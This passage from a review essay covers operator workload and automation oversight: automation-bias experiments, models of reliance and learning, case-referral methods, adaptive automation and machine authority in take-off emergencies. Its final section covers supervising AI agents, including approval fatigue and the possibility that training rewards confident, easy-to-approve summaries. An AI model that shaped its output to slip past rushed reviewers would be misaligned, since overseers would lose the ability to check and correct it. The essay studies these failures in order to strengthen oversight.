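| Blind compliance with alarms | 29% | 54% |
| Blind reliance on silence | 44% | 65% |
| Tracking score (maximum 250) | 156 | 202 |
| Detection score (maximum 125) | 102 | 99 |

A participant who instantly followed the aid on every trial would have earned about 100 detection points per 25 trials. Checking could therefore improve the detection score only a little, and each check took time away from tracking. Practice probably explains part of the improvement in tracking, but blind reliance was a sensible strategy with these payoffs, though it would have been a poor one if participants had lost 100 points for each missed threat.

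On average, people followed close to half of the alarms blindly, but few individuals were near that average. In the last 25 trials, 16 people blindly followed more than 90% of alarms and 15 blindly followed fewer than 10%. The workload was the same throughout, so the experiment shows how people adapt to a busy task but not how they would respond if it got busier.

### What operators inspect before accepting a diagnosis

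In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recorded which evidence participants opened before they accepted a diagnosis. The participants were engineering students supervising a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the cause. Participants had to click on each relevant reading to see it, and it then stayed visible for 10 seconds. Two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses, but for the most complex faults, participants also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

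The first experiment had 56 participants in four equal groups. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid gave only a diagnosis, the third's also listed actions to take, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them. The experimenters explicitly warned participants to check every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed it. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly.

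Most people were still checking the aid. While it was right, they opened an average of 93.5% of the readings they needed to check it. Even among the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it worked at their usual pace.

In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately after the decision about the wrong diagnosis and asked participants what they had seen.

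| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People with an aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 18 | 11 |
| Had opened all necessary information | 11 | 5 |
| Had checked incompletely | 7 | 6 |

Of the five people in the second experiment who had checked completely, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Alternatively, people who had just accepted the diagnosis might have misremembered the reading to match it. But faulty memory wouldn't explain why people in the first experiment who missed the error had not slowed down when they saw the contradictory readings.

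The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same kind of task, where the shares were 21% and 75%.

None of this shows that workload caused the errors, since Manzey and colleagues measured workload without varying it. Participants whose aid also carried out the repairs reported the largest drop in workload, but they checked the most complex faults less completely than the other groups did, mostly by leaving out the interventions. So reduced workload does not automatically lead to more checking. These participants did get better at recording carbon dioxide on time, so they seem to have used at least some of the attention they saved on other work.

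### When more demand does not mean more use

Patton cites four studies in which people depended more on automation as their tasks became harder, and two that found the opposite. The effect may depend on the operator's age. Schuler and Yang describe an experiment by McBride, Rogers and Fisk in which higher workload affected compliance among younger adults but not older ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang (2017) that Patton reviews, a higher task load changed neither trust nor reliance, but people spent less time looking at the automated task. If the researchers had recorded only reliance, they would have missed this drop in information gathering. Chien and colleagues (2019) found that compliance was higher under high load but narrow reliance was higher under low load, so a single measure of dependence could have concealed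 both effects.

Several early studies found that task difficulty did not affect whether people chose to switch automation on, although one of them had only 10 participants. Patton tested this with about 150 students in a simulated warehouse, where they dispatched full trucks and matched barcodes on packages. They could have the computer alert them when a truck was ready to leave. Making the work more demanding did not change how often they chose this help, possibly because it did not reduce their confidence in doing the task themselves. People used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their self-confidence was low.

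In Patton's second experiment, people looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, and their use of automation differed between the easiest and the hardest level. The third experiment changed how difficult the task seemed but not how difficult it was, and perceived workload influenced people's use of automation. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, report that Schwark and colleagues found something similar in visual search. People used an aid more when the experimenters labelled a task as difficult, whether or not it was. When the supposedly difficult tasks also paid more, people tended to rely on themselves. Operators who don't notice that extra work is making them less accurate may therefore see no reason to ask for help.

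Even if people use an aid more as their task gets harder, the increase may be too small. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment in which 127 people did a signal detection task with and without an aid. The aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between groups. Aided performance was always worse than that of an optimal strategy, and the gap was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

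The earlier formula for aided accuracy shows how this could happen. If a person who is right with probability p switches to the aid's answer in a constant share k of disagreements, they fall short of the aid's own accuracy r by

$$r - A = (1-k)(r-p)$$

With k = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the shortfall is 5 percentage points if the aid is right 80% of the time and 12.5 points if it is right 95% of the time. If a harder task cuts p to 0.6, the shortfall with the more accurate aid grows to 17.5 points. The person changes more answers on the harder task, but would have to raise k to keep the shortfall from growing. This is underreliance, whereas the fault-monitoring experiments show overreliance. People have no reason to look for a hidden fault, but a recommendation on the screen conflicts with a judgement they have already formed or can easily form.

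Zhang and colleagues compared response times with and without an aid when 36 students sorted shapes into circles and ellipses. Their measure of efficiency is

$$C(t) = \frac{\ln F_{\text{unaided}}(t)}{\ln F_{\text{aided}}(t)}$$

where F(t) is the share of responses given by time t. If 40% of unaided responses and 50% of aided ones arrive within 600 milliseconds, C is 1.32, which means that the aid makes people more efficient. In the experiment, correct advice generally left efficiency unchanged, although an aid that was right 82% of the time helped more with difficult shapes than with easy ones.

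The analysis left out four people who were right less than half the time when this aid gave wrong advice about difficult shapes. Zhang and colleagues took this low accuracy as a sign that the four weren't engaged in the task. But people who simply followed the aid would also have been wrong on these trials, so the exclusion may have removed some of the most reliant participants. Both this experiment and the one with 127 people made the main task harder without adding other work, which limits what they can show about operators with several tasks.

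### Learning about reliability while busy

An operator who accepts advice without checking it may never find out whether it was right. Busy operators may therefore stop learning how reliable the automation is. This is plausible but still a conjecture, because none of the experiments described here both varied workload and measured this learning.

Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared models of the learning process. They used data from experiments in which students classified ships with an aid, saw the correct answer every time, and then estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be right. The estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it, and the most recent outcome had a large influence. One of the models, the delta rule, updates the estimate R after each case:

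$$R_n = R_{n-1} + \alpha\,(x_n - R_{n-1})$$

Here x is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.1 and the aid's reliability suddenly drops from 95% to 55%, as it did in one of the experiments. The estimate then falls below 75% after 7 cases on average. An operator who learns the outcome of only one case in five would need about 35.

Slow learning is the milder problem. If the operator counts every unnoticed error as a success, the estimate never reaches the truth. When the operator notices a share g of the errors, it settles on average at

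$$1 - g\,(1-r)$$

In the experiment with the gauges, missed faults disappeared after 10 seconds and left no trace. If participants noticed 30% of them, a computer that caught 56% of faults would have seemed 87% reliable, and one that caught 87.5% would have seemed 96% reliable. This might explain why, to the surprise of Parasuraman and colleagues, people in the constant group who had seven faults to catch in every 10 minutes did not detect a significantly different share of them from people who had only two. Parasuraman and colleagues instead attributed the constant group's poor detection to people forming a fixed opinion of a device that behaves the same way at every encounter.

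Other evidence suggests that an operator can learn to check an aid without seeing many outcomes. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave half of the participants a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it failed again at the end, 2 of these 44 followed its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who were seeing their first failure. Among participants who worked for two hours, those who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. The difference lasted for the whole session, although trust in the aid slowly recovered. Noticing a single failure can therefore have a lasting effect on how much an operator checks, but a busy operator who checks less may miss such a failure.

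An experimenter could test this conjecture by varying the number of other tasks and telling half of the participants after every case whether the aid had been right. The other half would find out only when they checked. If workload interferes with learning mainly by preventing checks, it should distort the second group's estimates of the aid's accuracy much more than the first group's.

### Reviewing code and approving requests

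Outside the laboratory, AI systems can increase the number of cases people have to review. In software development, for example, developers usually review a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, before merging it. Suppose AI tools double the number of pull requests per developer at a company, while the share merged and the share later reverted stay flat.

If the total time for review also stays the same, each pull request gets half as much time as before. But developers may spend more time reviewing, or the changes may become smaller and quicker to check. The merge and revert rates don't show which of these happened. They can also stay flat when review gets worse, as this invented example shows.

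| Per 100 pull requests | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 20 |
| Faulty and rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Faulty and merged | 2 | 12 |
| Reverted later | 1 | 1 |

Six times as many faults get through the hasty review, but 92% of pull requests are merged and 1% reverted in both cases. This requires faults to become both more common and harder to discover afterwards. If neither changed and reviewers simply caught half as many faults, reverts would rise from 1 to 3 per 100. Unchanged merge and revert rates are some evidence against a simple collapse in review quality, but they don't show that people looked as carefully as before.

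Approval rates have a similar weakness when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, asks a person for permission before it acts. A high approval rate could mean that the agent makes sensible requests or that nobody is reading them. Suppose 50 of an agent's 1,000 requests are unsafe. An operator who examines every request and rejects exactly those 50 approves 95%. An operator who rejects 50 requests at random also approves 95%, but lets through about 47 of the unsafe ones.

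Records of what reviewers open, and for how long, would show who approves a change without opening it, but not who opens it without taking it in. In the two spacecraft experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information they needed to reject it.

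## Ways to give operators time to check

Too little time can make a good check impossible, though more time does not guarantee one. An organisation can make time for checks by sending operators fewer cases, helping them divide their time better, taking other work off them or making each check shorter. Some events leave no time to check whatever the organisation does, and for those it has to consider letting the machine decide.

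### Referring fewer cases

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) presents a method for choosing which cases reach the operator. A computer examines a batch of cases, decides some itself and refers the rest to the operator, who judges them without seeing the computer's assessment. The method accounts for the drop in people's accuracy as they receive more cases in a fixed period (their task load).

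In their radar task, each object on the screen is hostile or harmless. Missing a hostile object costs 12 points, and calling a harmless one hostile costs 8. If the computer gives an object a probability p of being hostile, the expected cost of its own best decision is

$$\min\{12p,\; 8(1-p)\}$$

An operator who receives w objects has a hit rate H(w) and a false alarm rate FA(w). The expected cost of letting the operator decide is

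$$12p\,[1-H(w)] + 8(1-p)\,FA(w)$$

The computer's cost minus the operator's cost is the object's referral index. The computer then proceeds in three steps:

1. For each possible load w, it calculates the index of every object in the batch.
2. It picks the w objects with the highest indices and adds these up, which gives the expected saving at that load.
3. It chooses the load with the largest saving, refers those objects and decides the others itself.

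The indices in this table come from a simple model that Kaza and colleagues found to match their participants fairly well. In the model, the operator needs 12 seconds per object, so they can classify ten in a two-minute round, with an 87% hit rate and a 4.6% false alarm rate. The system guesses at random on any objects left over.

| Probability that the object is hostile | Index with up to 10 objects | Index with 15 objects |
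|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | −1.05 |
| 20% | 1.79 | 0.53 |
| 40% | 3.96 | 2.64 |
| 95% | −1.10 | −2.57 |

The computer should classify an object itself if it is 95% likely to be hostile, because the operator would do worse on average. Referral helps most at 40%, where the computer's expected loss is highest. Suppose a batch contains ten objects at 40% and five at 20%, and the computer is certain about the rest. Referring only the ten reduces the loss by 39.6 points. Although all fifteen have a positive index, referring them all reduces the loss by only 29.0 points because the operator can no longer finish.

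Kaza and colleagues first estimated accuracy at loads of 6, 9, 12 and 15 objects with 28 participants. They then tested the method with 15 other people and discarded one person's data. Each person completed 24 two-minute rounds based on 12 batches of 30 objects. The method chose which objects to refer in half of the rounds, and a "blind" policy referred seven objects at random in the other half. The computer, which used a simpler rule than the operators, had 81% hits and 18% false alarms. Both policies referred a similar number of objects, but the penalty for errors was significantly lower with the method. In simulations with other settings, the method's penalty was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's.

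Most of this gain seems to come from choosing the right cases rather than varying their number. In the simulations, a policy that always referred the same number of cases, but picked the most useful ones, did almost as well as the full method. The method doesn't account for an operator falling behind or having other work, since it calculates the load only from the cases it refers. It may also overload slower people, because the accuracy estimates leave out ten of the first 28 participants, who had completed less than 55% of their tasks.

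The main objection is that the person never sees the cases the computer keeps, which were usually more than 20 of the 30 objects in a batch. If the computer is confidently wrong about an object, the index is low and the object stays with the computer. Unforeseen events can easily produce such errors. An organisation could have someone audit a random sample of the cases the computer decided, but a small sample finds few errors. If 5% of those decisions were wrong, checking one per batch for 12 batches would have a 46% chance of finding at least one error. The blind policy makes more serious errors, but it gives the operator a random sample of all cases.

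### Quick or thorough checks

Operators can also save time by checking some cases less thoroughly. In *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, Piyush Gupta and Vaibhav Srivastava calculate when this is worthwhile. A thorough check earns a larger reward than a quick one but takes longer, and every case in the queue subtracts c points per second. The operator's cognitive state, a number from 0 to 1 that combines fatigue and workload, rises during work and falls during rest. In their examples, it rises almost twice as fast during thorough checks as during quick ones, and people work fastest when it is 0.6.

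Leaving aside the effects on later cases, thorough service is better if

$$r_H - r_N > c\,q\,(t_H - t_N) + \frac{c\lambda}{2}\,(t_H^2 - t_N^2)$$

where r is the reward and t the time for thorough (H) or quick (N) service, q is the number of cases in the queue, including the current one, and λ is the arrival rate. Suppose a thorough check earns 10 points in 20 seconds and a quick one earns 6 points in 8 seconds. If c is 0.05 and a new case arrives every 20 seconds on average, the operator should check thoroughly when there are up to five cases. If fatigue makes every check take half as long again, the limit drops to three.

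The full model also includes the effects on later cases and lets the operator rest or skip a case. For an operator whose cognitive state is above its best level, the best policy changes from thorough to quick service as the queue grows, then to rest and finally to skipping. Rest would make later work faster, but when many cases are waiting, it delays them too much. Gupta and Srivastava prove that the actions follow this order if their durations differ enough. Otherwise, the best policy may go back and forth, for example by skipping cases at a queue length between those for thorough and quick service. Operators might not trust a system that gave such advice.

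The policy assumes that the system knows the operator's cognitive state, perhaps from brain activity or pupil size, and that the operator follows its recommendations. Gupta and Srivastava leave tests with people to future work. The model also assigns a fixed value to quick service, but a hurried check may achieve almost nothing if accuracy follows the S-shaped curve described earlier. In that case, the operator should check fewer cases and spend enough time on each. Gupta and Srivastava note that a designer should ideally control how quickly cases arrive so that skipping is never the best choice. If the operator has an aid, skipping a case may mean accepting its advice unchecked, so the objection about lost oversight applies here too.

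### Automation that steps in when load rises

An organisation can also free time for checking by automating operators' other tasks. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, people responded to gauge faults faster when the computer took over the tracking or fuel task. Adaptive automation takes over tasks only when operators need help, so they stay in practice by doing the tasks themselves the rest of the time.

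The system needs a trigger for stepping in. Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, in *Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, list five kinds: a critical event, a measure of the operator's performance, physiological signs, a model of the operator, or a combination of these. Each has a weakness. For example, a critical event may occur when the operator has plenty of time, and performance may drop only after the operator is overloaded.

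Gartenberg and colleagues tested a combined trigger in a task where people guided five simulated aircraft to targets and around hazards. Twice a second, a model estimated the probability that a hazard would damage an aircraft, based on the time left before contact, how long the operator took to look at the objects involved, and how often they looked at irrelevant ones. If the probability was high enough, the hazard flashed. The 22 students in the analysis made fewer errors when the correct hazard flashed than when a random one did. This comparison shows only that a correct cue is better than a misleading one, but the researchers also cite an earlier test in which the model's cues cut errors by more than half.

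The timing of the cue affected which errors people made. The combined trigger usually flashed the cue only once the situation was urgent, while a trigger based only on the critical event could flash it as soon as an aircraft was heading for a hazard. The early cue led to more memory and planning errors, in which people saw the danger, turned to something else and did not return in time. The later cue led to more perceptual errors, in which people looked at the danger too late or not at all.

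In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) studied what happens when automation takes over a task or hands it back. He used software that predicts workload by adding up the demands of everything a person is doing, then compared its predictions with people's behaviour. In his third study, 40 people did four tasks for 20 minutes: monitoring gauges, tracking a target, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Tracking switched between manual and automatic every five minutes. The software rated the demand of tracking at 11.3 when manual and 1.7 when automatic, so workload should have dropped as soon as the automation took over.

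Workload fell overall with automatic tracking, but the switches seemed to increase it for up to 30 seconds. People's pupils widened and they rated their workload higher. Rowan therefore added a temporary task with a demand of 7.6 to the model at each switch, which raised the predicted average workload from about 29 to between 30 and 31. Fifteen participants also didn't immediately notice that tracking was automatic, even though they had practised with the six cues that indicated it.

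The switches came at fixed times, so the study shows the burden of switching but doesn't test whether help triggered by high workload outweighs it. Suppose the automation takes over work that fills 40% of the operator's time, and each switch needs 6 seconds of attention. Turning it on and off takes 12 seconds, so it has to stay on for more than 30 seconds to save any time. Half of those 12 seconds come at the start of a rush, when the operator has the least time to spare. If the system can predict the rush, for instance from a flight schedule, it could switch earlier.

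### Making each check shorter

A short check may still be worth the time when a long one is not, provided it catches enough errors. Showing the aid's reasons can shorten a check, although reading them also takes time. In the experiment with uninhabited vehicles by Gegoff and colleagues, all participants could see the aid's score for each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A more detailed display also showed which hazards the aid had considered and how much each had changed the score. People who saw this display decided faster and more accurately, and reported a lower workload.

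The display suited the errors in the experiment, because the aid went wrong by leaving out a hazard or miscalculating its effect. If a storm added 14 minutes to a journey and the aid had added only 10, people could find the error by comparing the two numbers. The display would not have helped if the map itself had been wrong. Participants who accepted correct advice got credit only if they also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate, so some of the gain in the accuracy score may have come from better judgments about the information rather than better choices of vehicle.

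Most earlier studies that Gegoff and colleagues review found that showing more of an aid's reasoning didn't slow people down, but some found no improvement in accuracy, and at least one found that people became too ready to agree with the aid. Gegoff and colleagues gave everyone up to 60 seconds per mission in their own experiment, so their results don't show whether people would still use the extra detail with only 10 seconds.

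### When no time is left for human judgement

During take-off, even a very short check may take too long. If an engine fails on the runway, the crew must decide whether to stop or continue before the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, because above V1 it may not be able to stop on the runway. If the aircraft gains 4 knots per second, a failure 4 knots below V1 leaves the crew one second to decide.

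Toshiyuki Inagaki uses rejected take-offs to argue that the machine should have the authority to act when no time remains for human judgement. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The decision has a deadline that nobody can postpone.
2. A person can't notice the problem, make a judgement and act before the deadline.
3. The machine can.
4. The machine's diagnosis is reliable enough that its action leads to a better result on average than leaving the decision to the person.

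If all four hold, always giving the human the final say makes the outcome worse. The argument holds even if the human is in charge for the rest of the flight.

The fourth premise can be put as a calculation. Let r be the probability that the machine's diagnosis is right, G the benefit of a correct intervention and K the harm of a wrong one, both compared with leaving the decision to the crew. The machine should act if

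$$r > \frac{K}{G+K}$$

If a wrong intervention does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that the machine intervenes correctly (r) must exceed 0.8 for its interventions to help on average. For a failed engine, engineers can test in advance whether the system recognises the failure, and there are only two possible actions. Nobody has measured r for unforeseen events, and a high average over familiar failures is weak evidence of its value there. If r is only 0.5 for such events, the machine's interventions do more harm than good on average.

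The crew might also do badly in an unforeseen event, and with no time to think, they might do no better than chance. G is then larger and K smaller, so the machine can be less reliable and still be the better choice. But the event may mislead the machine too. On Air France flight 447, a system with the authority to follow the flight director's cue to raise the nose would have made the stall worse.

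But keeping the aircraft nearly level did not require knowing what had failed. A machine could be allowed to take a temporary action that is safe under most explanations of the failure and leave the diagnosis to the crew. This relies less on the fourth premise and gives people time to check, but it isn't possible in every emergency. At V1, for example, no action can postpone the choice between stopping and continuing.

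A transfer of authority also has to be obvious to the crew. If they miss it, as some of Rowan's participants missed the switch to automatic tracking, they may work against the machine. The transfer also leaves the operator responsible for a decision they did not influence, unless the organisation changes who is accountable.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

People who supervise AI agents rarely have to decide within one second, but they may have to approve many actions in a row. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current designs make this oversight harder and gradually weaken people's ability to do it.

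In their account, users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, tools and actions, which it produces faster than anyone can review them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation they need to spot errors. Developers may also treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next system. Training could then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

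The evidence for these steps is uneven. Research on earlier kinds of automation, including the experiments on people out of the loop, supports the claim that people lose awareness. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' reports and early studies, and they describe the training loop as a possibility. They propose six groups of supports. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each would affect the operator's time.

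| Support | Examples | Effect on the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; answering a question before approving | Longer decisions |
| Decision design | Letting the agent act alone within limits; grouping related changes; automatic checks | Fewer or shorter decisions |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times; planting known errors | Some extra cases |
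| Training and exercises | Doing the task regularly without AI | Time away from reviewing |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotations and shifts | More people needed |
| Role design | Removing targets for volume of output | More time allowed per decision |

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections: that people will adapt, that better tools and more transparency will be enough, and that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. Another objection is that many of their supports take up the scarce time they are meant to protect. When timed in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the advice overrelied less but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. A busy operator might also type anything that gets them past an extra step.

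The queueing formula shows when an operator has time for the extra step. Suppose an agent sends requests at random times, averaging one a minute, and a review takes 45 seconds on average. If review times are exponentially distributed, the operator is busy 75% of the time and requests wait 2.25 minutes on average. If an added question lengthens the average review to a minute, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. But if the agent is also allowed to handle half the requests alone, the operator is busy 50% of the time and the average wait falls to 1 minute, even with the longer reviews.

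Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several supports, and their decision design treats expert attention as scarce. In this example, however, half of the agent's actions no longer reach the operator, so the objection to referring fewer cases applies again. The organisation has to decide which actions are harmless enough to leave unchecked. It can make this easier by requiring the agent's actions to be reversible where possible, so that someone can still undo an error found later.

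An organisation can test whether the remaining reviews work by planting errors, because it then knows how many there were to catch. Approval rates and the developer review data discussed earlier can't show this. The method needs many cases, though. If one request in twenty contains a planted error, an operator has to review 400 requests to see 20 of them, which takes almost seven hours at one a minute. If the operator catches 12 of the 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The organisation also has to make sure that a planted error does no damage if the operator misses it.

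Few studies show how these supports work in daily use. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial verification tasks or is largely conceptual, and that researchers are only beginning to study what users do. A field trial could add a step to half of the reviews, plant the same errors in both halves and record how long people take. If people caught more errors only by letting more requests pile up, they would still not have enough time for all the reviews.
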